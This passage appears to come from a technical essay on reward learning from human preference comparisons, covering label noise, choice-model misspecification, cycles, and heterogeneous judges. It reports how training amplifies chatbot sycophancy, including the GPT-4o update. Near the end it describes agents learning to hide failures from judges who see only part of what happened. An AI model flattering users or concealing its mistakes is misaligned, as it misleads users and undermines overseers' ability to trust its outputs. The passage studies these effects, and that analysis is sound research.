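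The developer has to choose κ, and the right value could vary widely, since an automatic check by Pan and colleagues flagged between 1 and 48 per cent of the labels in five public datasets. Their theoretical guarantee covers only the examples that the method keeps. If the odd rating came from the only judge who noticed an error shared by all three answers, SelectiveRM would discard the most valuable of the three labels.

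### A few trusted labels

A small set of carefully checked labels would help with most of these difficulties. It would test the assumption, made by the methods above, that most labels are right, and it would provide an estimate of the flip rate. If an expert rechecks 200 comparisons and disagrees with 40, the estimate is 0.2, with a 95 per cent margin of roughly 0.055 either way. This margin matters because the upper end of the range is close to 0.26, an assumed rate that made the gap in the earlier table grow without limit. Estimating a separate rate for each judge, or for long and short responses, would require hundreds of rechecked labels in every group.

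The developer can also use the expert's disagreements to check whether the mistakes are random. If 35 of the 40 disputed labels favour the longer answer, the developer has found a bias, and a uniform flip rate is the wrong correction. But an expert who shares that bias will confirm most of the mistaken labels, so the estimated error rate will be too low.

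## What happens when the choice formula is wrong

Direct fitting doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model to describe people exactly. The model assumes that judges sometimes err, yet most of the 2017 agents learned well from a simulated judge who never did. How wrong the formula can be before it does harm depends on what the developer needs from the reward and on which pairs the judges compare.

### Three rates that no reward fits

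In an earlier example, A beat B in 73 per cent of comparisons and B beat C equally often, so the formula predicted that A would beat C 88 per cent of the time. Suppose A in fact beats C only 73 per cent of the time. A judge who always knows the right order, but presses the wrong button 27 per cent of the time however wide the gap, would produce these rates. The first two rates imply that A is 2 units above C, and the third implies that it is 1 unit above, so no reward fits all three. If the judges compare each pair equally often, the loss is lowest when the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both about 0.68:

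| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 73% | 66% |
| B beats C | 73% | 66% |
| A beats C | 73% | 80% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the order is right because the best fit always gives each option the same total number of wins as in the data. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 146 times, and its predicted wins also add up to 146. When judges compare all pairs equally often, the fit therefore ranks the options by how many comparisons they won, even if the curve behind the choices isn't logistic. Voting theorists call this ranking a Borda count. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, cite a finding that DPO in effect performs one.

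The sizes of the gaps are less reliable. If the judges compare A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the fitted gap between A and B falls from 0.68 to 0.52, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. With the right formula and enough data, the mix of pairs would not affect the fitted gaps.

When some pairs are never compared, even the order of the fitted rewards can be wrong. Say there are four options, W, X, Y and Z, from best to worst, and the same judge picks the better of any two 73 per cent of the time. If the judge compares only W with X, W with Z, and Y with Z, the formula fits the data perfectly with a gap of 1 in each pair. X and Z are then both 1 unit below W, and Y is 1 unit above Z, so Y is level with W and above X, although the judge would pick X over Y 73 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues point out that in data for language models, a response typically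 appears in only one comparison. The reward model has to connect the responses through their similarities and the choice formula, so the formula matters more than it would if every response were compared with every other.

### A counterexample with four responses

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, constructed a case in which the fitted reward leads to the wrong conclusion about the judges. A user has stated a false belief. Responses a and b agree with it, while c and d correct it. The language model writes a 10 per cent of the time, b 50, c 30 and d 10, and the judges compare pairs drawn at these rates. The fitted rewards are −0.274 for a, 0.024 for b, 0.145 for c and −0.281 for d. The table compares the judges' preferences with the predictions that follow from these rewards:

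| Pair | Judges who prefer the first | Prediction | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 49.1% | 42.6% | 16% |
| a or c | 41.4% | 39.7% | 9% |
| a or d | 12.6% | 50.2% | 3% |
| b or c | 35.6% | 47.0% | 47% |
| b or d | 98.0% | 57.6% | 16% |
| c or d | 5.6% | 60.5% | 9% |

The reward model ranks d last, although d beats c in 94.4 per cent of their comparisons and beats a in 87.4 per cent. This happens because d is compared most often with b, and loses almost every time. If the judges had compared all six pairs equally often, the fit would have ranked b first, with d close behind, and c, which ranked first above, would have come third.

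Shapira and colleagues examined whether judges who favour agreement produce a reward that favours it too. For each comparison between an agreeing and a correcting response, they calculate the reward gap that would explain the judges' choices under Bradley-Terry. Weighted by how often the language model writes each response, these gaps average 0.316 in favour of agreement. If the formula were right, the fitted rewards would have the same average gap. Instead, agreeing responses score 0.066 less than correcting ones on average. The calculation assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score, so collecting more comparisons would not remove the discrepancy.

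However, the reversal depends on measuring the judges' lean in log-odds, where the 98 per cent majority for b over d counts as a gap of 3.9 and dominates the average. By a simple count of votes, agreeing responses win only 48 per cent of these comparisons, so the judges lean slightly towards correction, in the same direction as the fitted reward. When the formula is wrong, what the judges favour on average depends on how the average is calculated.

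Shapira and colleagues also limit how far the two measures can diverge. If all the probabilities, observed and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are wrong by ε on average, then

$$\text{lean of the reward}\;\ge\;\text{lean of the judges}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

The example includes a 98 per cent preference, so δ is 0.02. The bound then guarantees a lean towards agreement only if the predictions are off by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, and they are off by 17. The bound allows slightly larger errors when preferences are milder, up to an average of 2.8 points if none is stronger than 90 per cent. Shapira and colleagues chose the numbers to prove that a reversal is possible, and don't suggest that any group of judges has these preferences.

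### Preference cycles

The four responses contain a cycle in which b beats d, d beats c, and c beats b, so no reward function can score the winner higher in all three comparisons. Changing the choice formula doesn't help if the new formula also gives the option with the higher reward more than half the votes.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If every judge compares every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same reward and predicts a tie for each pair. Equal rewards are a fair summary of a group with no favourite, but they omit that, whichever option the agent picks, two judges would have preferred the same alternative.

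Mohri and Zhong mention an approach by Munos and colleagues that doesn't use a reward. It treats the comparison as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy picks each option a third of the time.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps the reward but makes it a distribution over ratings instead of a single score. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that a rating drawn from the first response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which all the distributions have the same bell-like shape (a Gumbel distribution) and differ only in position. More varied distributions can represent some cycles. Suppose A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or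 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. In any such cycle of three, at least one of the probabilities can't exceed about 62 per cent, so the method could not represent the cycle among b, c and d. If a developer reduces each distribution to its average for training, the cycle among A, B and C also disappears, because all three averages are 5.

On four benchmarks of reward models, a version with 7 billion parameters averaged 70.4 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion. But the Bradley-Terry model was clearly ahead on two of the four. The two systems also started from different language models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the choice formula.

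### Keeping only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that a correct ranking is enough for language models, and they replace the logistic curve with a weaker assumption. They assume only that a judge's chance of ranking a pair correctly rises with the true gap in reward, from one half towards 1. Most judgements of a pair then favour the better response, so a reward model that always predicts the majority's choice ranks responses correctly. The assumption still rules out cycles and a consistent preference for something like length, the latter because the chance of a mistake can depend only on the gap.

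They prove a guarantee for this setting. Pick two small numbers ε and δ. If the reward model agrees with at least 1 − δε of the labels, and the judges are right with probability at least

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+1-3\varepsilon}+\varepsilon$$

on all but a share κ of the pairs, then the model orders at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of the pairs correctly. These conditions are demanding. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the model must reproduce 99.75 per cent of the labels and the judges must be right 97.3 per cent of the time, and the guarantee is still only that 75 per cent of pairs, less κ, are in the right order. In the paper's own illustrations of judges with various levels of skill, between 67 and 84 per cent of labels are correct. The informal argument about majorities is therefore more useful in practice than the theorem.

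One way to get more accurate labels is to show judges pairs of responses with a wider gap in reward. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing responses to different prompts does this under fairly general conditions, because the quality of responses varies between prompts as well as within them. Such comparisons would also connect responses that are otherwise never compared. But they require a judge to decide, for example, whether a recipe is better than a piece of legal advice, and the proof assumes that this is no harder than choosing between two recipes with the same gap in reward.

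Sun and colleagues also propose a method without a formula for pairs. They train an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single response, whether it won its comparison, and use the log-odds of winning as the reward. In the example with three rates of 73 per cent, A wins 73 per cent of its comparisons, B half and C 27 per cent, so their rewards are about 1, 0 and −1. Developers can use any standard classifier, and Sun and colleagues report that the method performed well across more than 12,000 training runs with different language models, amounts of data and error rates. The disadvantage is that the classifier doesn't take the other response into account, so a mediocre response that was compared only with terrible ones gets a high score.

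### A guarantee that doesn't depend on how people choose

Mohri and Zhong make no assumption about how the labels are produced. They prove that for neural networks trained with the standard loss, a low training loss does not guarantee a low ranking error, which is the share of comparisons in which the model's order contradicts the label.

The proof uses a pair of responses so similar that the network can't give them very different scores. Suppose the largest gap it can produce is 0.01. Scoring the two responses equally gives a loss of 0.693, and scoring the preferred one 0.01 higher gives 0.688. A model can therefore come within 0.005 of the best possible loss without ranking the pair. Mohri and Zhong treat such a tie as choosing one of the responses, so it counts as an error when the other was preferred. This is a worst case, and mistakes about nearly identical responses usually do little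 harm, as the previous section's pole-on-a-cart experiment suggested.

Their remedy is to subtract a margin γ inside the loss, as Meta did for Llama 2. A wrongly ranked pair then has a loss of at least log(1 + e^γ), which gives a simple bound:

$$\text{ranking error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{average loss}}{\log(1+e^{\gamma})}$$

With a margin of 3 and an average loss of 0.3, the model contradicts at most 10 per cent of the labels, however people made their choices. A fuller version of the theorem compares the model with the best model of its kind and adds terms for what such models can't fit.

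The bound is useful only if the judges nearly agree. When they disagree, any set of scores contradicts some of them, so the average loss stays high. If the judges split 73 to 27 on every pair, the bound on the error is at least 54 per cent for any model or margin, which is worse than the 50 per cent error from tossing a coin. In general, the bound is at least twice the share of minority votes, so at 95 per cent agreement it can be as low as 10 per cent. Without assumptions about the choice formula, one can therefore prove little about contested comparisons.

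The margin also distorts the sizes of the gaps. For a preference of 73 per cent, the standard loss is lowest at a gap of 1, and with a margin of 1 it is lowest at 1.64. A fixed margin forces the model to separate responses that mean the same thing, so Mohri and Zhong reduce the margin when two responses are close in meaning. They tested this version of DPO on UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. SimPO, the other method in the comparison, uses the same margin for every pair. The figures are the share of test pairs ranked in agreement with the label:

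| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | Margin depends on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses differ clearly in meaning | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Responses are similar | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Hardest similar pairs | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

In a separate test with another language model, an automatic evaluator preferred the new method's responses to DPO's 58.5 per cent of the time. The labels in UltraFeedback come from AI, so the experiment tests the loss but not any assumption about how people choose.

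### Learning the choice formula from the data

Economists have long estimated choice models without fixing the curve in advance. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies the idea to language models. He starts from the link that DPO makes between reward gaps and shifts in a policy's odds. If t is the logarithm of the shift for a pair A and B,

$$t=\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\qquad\quad P(A\succ B)=\Psi(t)$$

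DPO takes Ψ to be logistic. Kallus allows Ψ to be any curve that never falls as t increases, and learns it together with the policy. The pair still affects the choice probability only through the single number t, so statisticians call this a single-index model.

His first method finds the best curve for each candidate policy and keeps the policy whose curve fits the labels best. Suppose a candidate assigns three pairs the shifts 0.5, 1 and 2, and the first response wins 60, 75 and 70 per cent of the time. The curve cannot fall as the shift increases, so the best fit is 60 per cent for the first pair and 72.5 per cent for the other two, if the judges compared those two equally often. A candidate that swaps the last two shifts fits all three rates exactly, so the method prefers it. Kallus proves that this method finds the right policy as the data grow, but small changes in the policy can make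 the fit jump, which makes training difficult. His second method smooths the curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar values of t, and errors in the estimated curve then have only a small effect on the policy. The third method adjusts the policy without estimating a curve, so that pairs whose first response won have higher values of t than pairs whose first response lost.

Even when the curve is unknown, data with enough variety can recover the relative sizes of the rewards as well as their order. If the curve always rises, pairs with the same win rate must have the same reward gap. So when A beats B as often as B beats C, B's reward is exactly halfway between those of A and C. Many such equalities together provide a scale for comparing gaps. But in the example where A, B and C all win at 73 per cent, the curve is flat, so any positive gaps fit equally well.

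The data can't determine the unit of reward, for the same reason that they can't determine β. Kallus therefore has the developer limit how far the policy may move from the reference model on average, and scales the rewards until the policy reaches that limit. In the standard method, the developer instead sets the penalty for moving, and the logistic curve fixes the unit of reward.

The method also needs a single curve for all judges and all prompts. If people judge medical answers more carefully than jokes, the two kinds of prompt have different curves, and the method will misestimate some of the gaps. Kallus tested his methods on artificial data and on the language model Qwen3 with UltraFeedback. The methods still worked when the logistic formula was wrong, and he presents these results as a proof of concept.

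### Comparisons as strict constraints

One can also drop the curve by assuming that the judge never makes a mistake, which makes each comparison a hard constraint on the reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does this for rewards that are weighted sums of a few measurable features. Each comparison then becomes a linear inequality in the weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy all of them.

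One task is to design lockdown rules for a pandemic. Let c be the penalty for each critically ill patient per 1,000 people, and s the penalty for each extra level of restrictions. Suppose the judge would accept three more levels to avoid three patients, but not to avoid only one. The first answer means that c is greater than s, and the second that it is less than 3s. The learner then looks for a question whose answer depends on which of the remaining weights are right. Asking whether to accept one more level to avoid three patients would be useless, since the answer is yes for all of them. Asking about two more levels to avoid one patient splits the range at c = 2s. The learner can ask such questions without running a simulation, because they need only hypothetical totals for each feature.

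Strict constraints can thus measure how much one thing is worth in terms of another, if the learner can vary the amounts freely. But the method does not tolerate mistakes. If the same judge carelessly refuses to accept one more level in exchange for avoiding two patients, s must be greater than 2c. This contradicts the first answer, so no weights satisfy all the constraints. Under Bradley-Terry, the wrong answer would only have shifted the estimate.

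Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose strict constraints for comparisons made by a language model. They point out that researchers developed Bradley-Terry to describe people, and that it is flawed even for that purpose. They still used it to simulate human judges. They tested the full system on the lockdown task, on insulin doses for diabetes patients and on motorway driving, and measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of 500 courses of events matched the true reward's ranking. The learned rewards matched the true ranking more closely than rewards a language model wrote directly from a task description. The system also has a language model choose the features, so its success can't be attributed to the constraints alone.

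### Improving the policy without a reward

A more radical alternative is to use comparisons to choose between policies, without inferring a reward at all. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, object that reward models overfit their data and give unreliable scores to behaviour unlike anything in it. Their algorithm, BSAD, works backwards from the last step of a task:

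1. In each state at the last step, it has the available actions compete in pairs until one is very likely to beat every other more than half the time.
2. It moves one step earlier and repeats the contest there, following the actions it has already chosen for the rest of the task.
3. It continues until it reaches the first step.

A contest between single attempts can favour the wrong action. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a gamble, and the numbers here are added for illustration. One action always earns 1. The other earns 10 one time in ten and 0.9 otherwise, an average of 1.81. A judge who compares single attempts will prefer the safe action nine times out of ten. A reward model that captured the sizes of these outcomes would allow them to be averaged, but an algorithm that only counts wins has no sizes to average. BSAD therefore shows the judge two batches of attempts and asks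 which has the higher average. With 7 attempts in each batch, the gamble wins 52 per cent of the time, and with 20 it wins 88 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the judge compares the two averages without error, although they say the analysis extends to other choice formulas. They argue that comparing moderately sized batches shouldn't be much harder than comparing single attempts. But it may well be harder for a judge who has to watch 40 attempts and notice that two rare successes outweigh 18 slightly disappointing results.

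Zhang and colleagues prove that BSAD finds the best policy with high probability, after a number of attempts that depends on the task much as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward. One difference is that their bound on attempts grows with the cube of the number of actions, while the bound for a comparable ordinary algorithm grows in proportion to it. Going from two actions to ten multiplies the first bound by 125 and the second by 5. BSAD also keeps a separate record of contests for every state, so it suits small tasks in which the same states recur better than it suits chatbots, where the same conversation rarely occurs twice.

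For larger policies, one can compare versions of the whole policy instead of single actions. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) uses zeroth-order optimisation, which improves a system without calculating gradients. The method nudges the policy's parameters in a random direction, compares the behaviour before and after, and moves towards whichever is better. If the choice formula is known, the share of votes also indicates how much better that behaviour is, and therefore how large a step to take. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) addresses the case where the formula is unknown. A majority for the new behaviour then shows only that the nudge was in a good direction, but this inference holds for any formula that gives the better option more than half the votes.

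Like COACH, these methods can't keep learning without the judge, so they use judgements less efficiently than a reward model does. They need new comparisons for each direction in which they nudge the policy, and a large neural network has billions of parameters to adjust.

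## Whether human errors cancel out or build up

Direct fitting can average out random errors but not systematic ones, so the choice between the two schools depends heavily on how much of the error in real judgements is random.

Suppose a chatbot can give an accurate answer or a flattering one whose reward is 0.5 lower. Judges who follow the Bradley-Terry formula pick the accurate answer 62 per cent of the time. If they also give flattery a bonus of 1 without realising it, the flattering answer looks better by 0.5 and wins 62 per cent of the time. With 11 comparisons, there is an 80 per cent chance that most of them favour the flattering answer, and with 101 the chance is over 99 per cent. More data therefore makes the learner more likely to rank the flattering answer above the accurate one.

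Training on this reward greatly amplifies a modest bias. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, weighted by λ = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of flattery by e⁵, or about 148. A chatbot that flattered users in 10 per cent of its answers before training would do so in 94 per cent afterwards.

### Carelessness, ignorance, bias and disagreement

A judge who picks the worse answer may have been careless, may not know enough to tell which is better, or may lean towards something irrelevant such as length. Or the judge may want something different from other people, in which case the judgement isn't an error at all. These causes leave different traces:

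| Cause | The same judge answers again | Another judge answers | Many judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The answer often changes | The slip rarely recurs | Errors largely cancel out |
| Ignorance | A guess changes, a false belief doesn't | Others with the same gap in knowledge go wrong too | Convincing mistakes win |
| Bias | The lean stays | Most judges share it | The bias becomes part of the reward |
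| Real disagreement | The answer stays | It depends on who is asked | One reward has to merge several groups |

Many datasets contain only anonymous choices between two options, which show none of these traces. Suppose judges split evenly between two answers. If every judge is choosing at random, a developer should average out the split. If half firmly prefer each answer, the developer should consider personalising the chatbot. If nobody has a preference but the form makes them pick one, the developer should ask a better question. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no method can distinguish these three cases using only anonymous forced choices, however many there are.

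Asking the same judges the same question twice separates stable disagreement from momentary variation. If judges split 60 to 40, two different judges disagree 48 per cent of the time. If individual judges also contradict themselves 48 per cent of the time, all the variation is momentary, and if they never do, all of it is stable. If they contradict themselves 30 per cent of the time, the remaining 18 points, or three eighths of the disagreement, are stable. To find out how many judges have no preference, the developer must also let them abstain. The method assumes that judges don't just repeat a first answer they remember. Saravanan and colleagues tested it on artificial data.

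Repeated questions can't reveal a bias that everyone shares. Judges who all favour flattery agree with each other and with themselves.

### Estimates of noise in public datasets

The automatic check that Pan and colleagues ran on five public datasets used Cleanlab, a tool that searches for labels that look wrong according to a model's predictions. It flagged these shares of the labels:

| Dataset | Who judged | Labels flagged |
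|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is the set of chatbot comparisons published by Anthropic. If its flagged labels were all random flips, the rule from Chowdhury and colleagues implies that a learner would need about 20 times as many labels as it would without flips. For SHP, it would need about 500 times as many.

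However, a flagged label is not necessarily a mistake. In the flattery example, a model trained on the judgements would learn that flattery wins, so the flagged labels would be the 38 per cent in which the judge picked the better answer. Pan and colleagues also work with scores for single responses. If a mediocre response won against a terrible one, a model given only the mediocre response may flag the win as a mistake, although the judge was right. This could inflate the figures for datasets built from comparisons.

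HH-RLHF also combines two sets of instructions. Judges had to prefer the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons, and the more harmless one in the other half. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this as an example of hidden context, which is anything that influences the judgement but isn't in the reward model's input. Two judges can follow their instructions perfectly and still give opposite labels to similar pairs. The 39 per cent therefore measures how poorly the labels fit a model, and nobody knows how much of it is random error.

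### Judges who contradict themselves

A more direct test is to compare a judge's answers with the same judge's other answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, did this with two datasets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a difference of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. By this standard, 20 per cent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM cases included 44 in which the content was exactly the same, and the researchers sorted these by likely cause:

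| Example | Scores from one judge | Likely cause | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | No real opinion | 57% |
| A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | Opinion formed on the spot | 32% |
| A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 | Misreading | 9% |
| Agreement with a political statement | 63 and 85 | Real but unsettled opinion | 2% |

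The causes are the researchers' interpretation. They report that all inconsistent ratings of generic content came from judges without an opinion, but they had defined the no-opinion category partly by whether the content was generic.

In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. One judge gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. Inconsistent judges also tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half rated harm 13 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

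Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the errors tend to go in one direction. Carelessness alone could explain some of this, because ratings can't go past the ends of the scale. A judge who picks numbers at random averages 50, so on a prompt that deserves 90 the errors average −40. Someone who rates everything close to 100 also has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the same number of judges at random would change some close verdicts too, so the 18.6 per cent isn't all due to inconsistency. The stricter judges weren't necessarily right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the others would produce a better reward model.

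Removing unreliable judges in advance would be difficult. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, and judges who had passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

Comparisons avoid the problem with the ends of the scale, since a random choice between two options favours neither. They also seem to produce somewhat more agreement between judges. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five people judged images by both methods. The average correlation between two judges' rankings was 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, although the scores on another measure of agreement were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.53. Higher agreement can come from less random error or from a shared bias.

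### How a preference for agreement spreads

Chatbots often agree with users who are wrong, a habit called sycophancy, and it tends to get stronger when developers train them on human preferences. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let m be the average of e^(r/λ), where r is the reward, calculated separately for answers that agree and answers that correct the user. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

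$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}}+(1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

In the flattery example, p is 0.1, m is 148 for flattering answers and 1 for accurate ones, and the change is 84 percentage points. If the model had flattered in only 0.1 per cent of its answers before training, the same reward would raise the share to 13 per cent. If the model were so confident in the facts that it never agreed with a false belief, the share would stay at zero, because there would be no flattering answers for training to reinforce.

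When training pressure is weak, only the average reward of each group of answers matters. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high scores can dominate. Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.3 and the rest score 1. Agreement scores worse on average, and training with λ = 1 lowers its share slightly, from 10 to 9.4 per cent. Under the stronger pressure of λ = 0.1, its share rises to 99.6 per cent, nearly all of it from the answers that score 1. A developer who only compares average scores would miss this increase.

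Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user, using factual questions with known answers. In each prompt, the user either suggested a wrong answer, with a remark such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and the reward models scored them. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

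They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the second half of the explanation, which links reward to behaviour.

The first half, from judges to reward, has less support, because a reward model that can't tell true answers from false ones may also favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. People may do this because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason is important, sycophancy should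 be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is λ log(m_agree/m_correct), or 0.5 in the flattery example, which exactly cancels the gap. The penalty is in effect a model of the judge with a single bias, and it applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer needs to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably.

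### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

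The tests before release did not prevent this. Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

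The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. Users also rate responses to prompts they wrote themselves, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy when the rater wrote the prompt. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On that account, users' ratings accurately recorded what pleased them at the time but were a poor guide to what they would want on reflection.

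The update combined several changes, and OpenAI suspects that each may have contributed, so the case is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI also saw some cases in which the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. The case is still good evidence that feedback from a very popular product can be biased in one direction.

### Mistakes the judge can't see

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for fluent but wrong answers as a common bias in human feedback. Training can make this problem worse even if the judges stay the same. Suppose half of a chatbot's wrong answers contain an obvious mistake, which judges notice 90 per cent of the time, and half contain a subtle one, which they notice 20 per cent of the time. At first, the judges miss 45 per cent of the mistakes. The reward discourages obvious mistakes much more strongly, so these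 disappear first. Once they are gone, the judges miss 80 per cent of the mistakes that remain.

An error rate measured before training can therefore be far too low for the trained model. Lang and colleagues describe a similar effect in which an agent learns to hide its failures from a judge who sees only part of what happened. In both cases the agent need not intend to deceive, because training favours whatever the judges fail to notice.

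### What one reward leaves out when judges differ

Even careful and well-informed judges want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of judges have high incomes and value an answer that mentions the grant at 1 less than one that doesn't, while the other 20 per cent value it at 5 more. (The rewards are added for illustration.) The average value of mentioning it and the share of votes for it are

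$$0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times 5=0.2 \qquad\quad 0.8\,\sigma(-1)+0.2\,\sigma(5)=0.41$$

Mentioning the grant is better on average, but most judges prefer leaving it out, and its fitted reward is 0.35 lower than that of leaving it out. The logistic curve is nearly flat at 5, so the low-income judges would have hardly any more influence if the grant were worth 50 to them. Regression on numerical ratings would recover the average, provided everyone used the scale the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that limiting the influence of extreme preferences can also be good, since catering to the people who feel most strongly may be dangerous.

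They prove that a fitted reward does rank options by their average value if judges' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because judges disagree much more about one answer than about the other. They also prove that, without such a condition, no deterministic method can always recover the right order from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) applies the same argument to DPO. Fitting a reward also works like an election, so judges can sometimes gain by voting tactically, for example by marking down the strongest rival to their favourite answer.

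If developers can ask each judge the same question several times, they can estimate how strongly that judge feels before averaging. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, analyse such methods. In one of them, a judge who picks an option W times out of d gets the estimated gap

$$\Big(1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1W\Big)-\Big(1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1{d-W}\Big)$$

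with a sum of zero when W or d − W is zero. The average error of this estimate shrinks exponentially as d grows, and Aiyer and Shao prove that the required number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the method must detect. The number can still be impractical. In the Pell Grant example, the estimates average out on the right side of zero only after about 40 repetitions per judge, and the method treats the fortieth answer as independent of the first. LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had fewer than three votes per user in an early dataset, and those votes were mostly not repetitions of one question.

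Comparisons can also hide groups among the judges. Suppose half the judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The judges split evenly on every pair. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. A fitted reward gives all three answers the same score in both cases, although nobody's favourite is B in the first case or A in the second. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of at least three responses. Asking each judge to rank all three answers would distinguish the two populations.

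Developers can at least detect that something is hidden. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that the reward depends on something the model can't see. They tested this on HH-RLHF by training reward models on each half of the data and on both. They then checked how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

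| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness judgements, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end of the range penalises responses on which the two kinds of judgement conflict. This made the reward model considerably safer with little loss of accuracy, and it required no record of which instructions a judge had followed. But the same rule would also penalise responses that mention the Pell Grant, because the range of rewards for mentioning it is wide.

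### Improving the judgements

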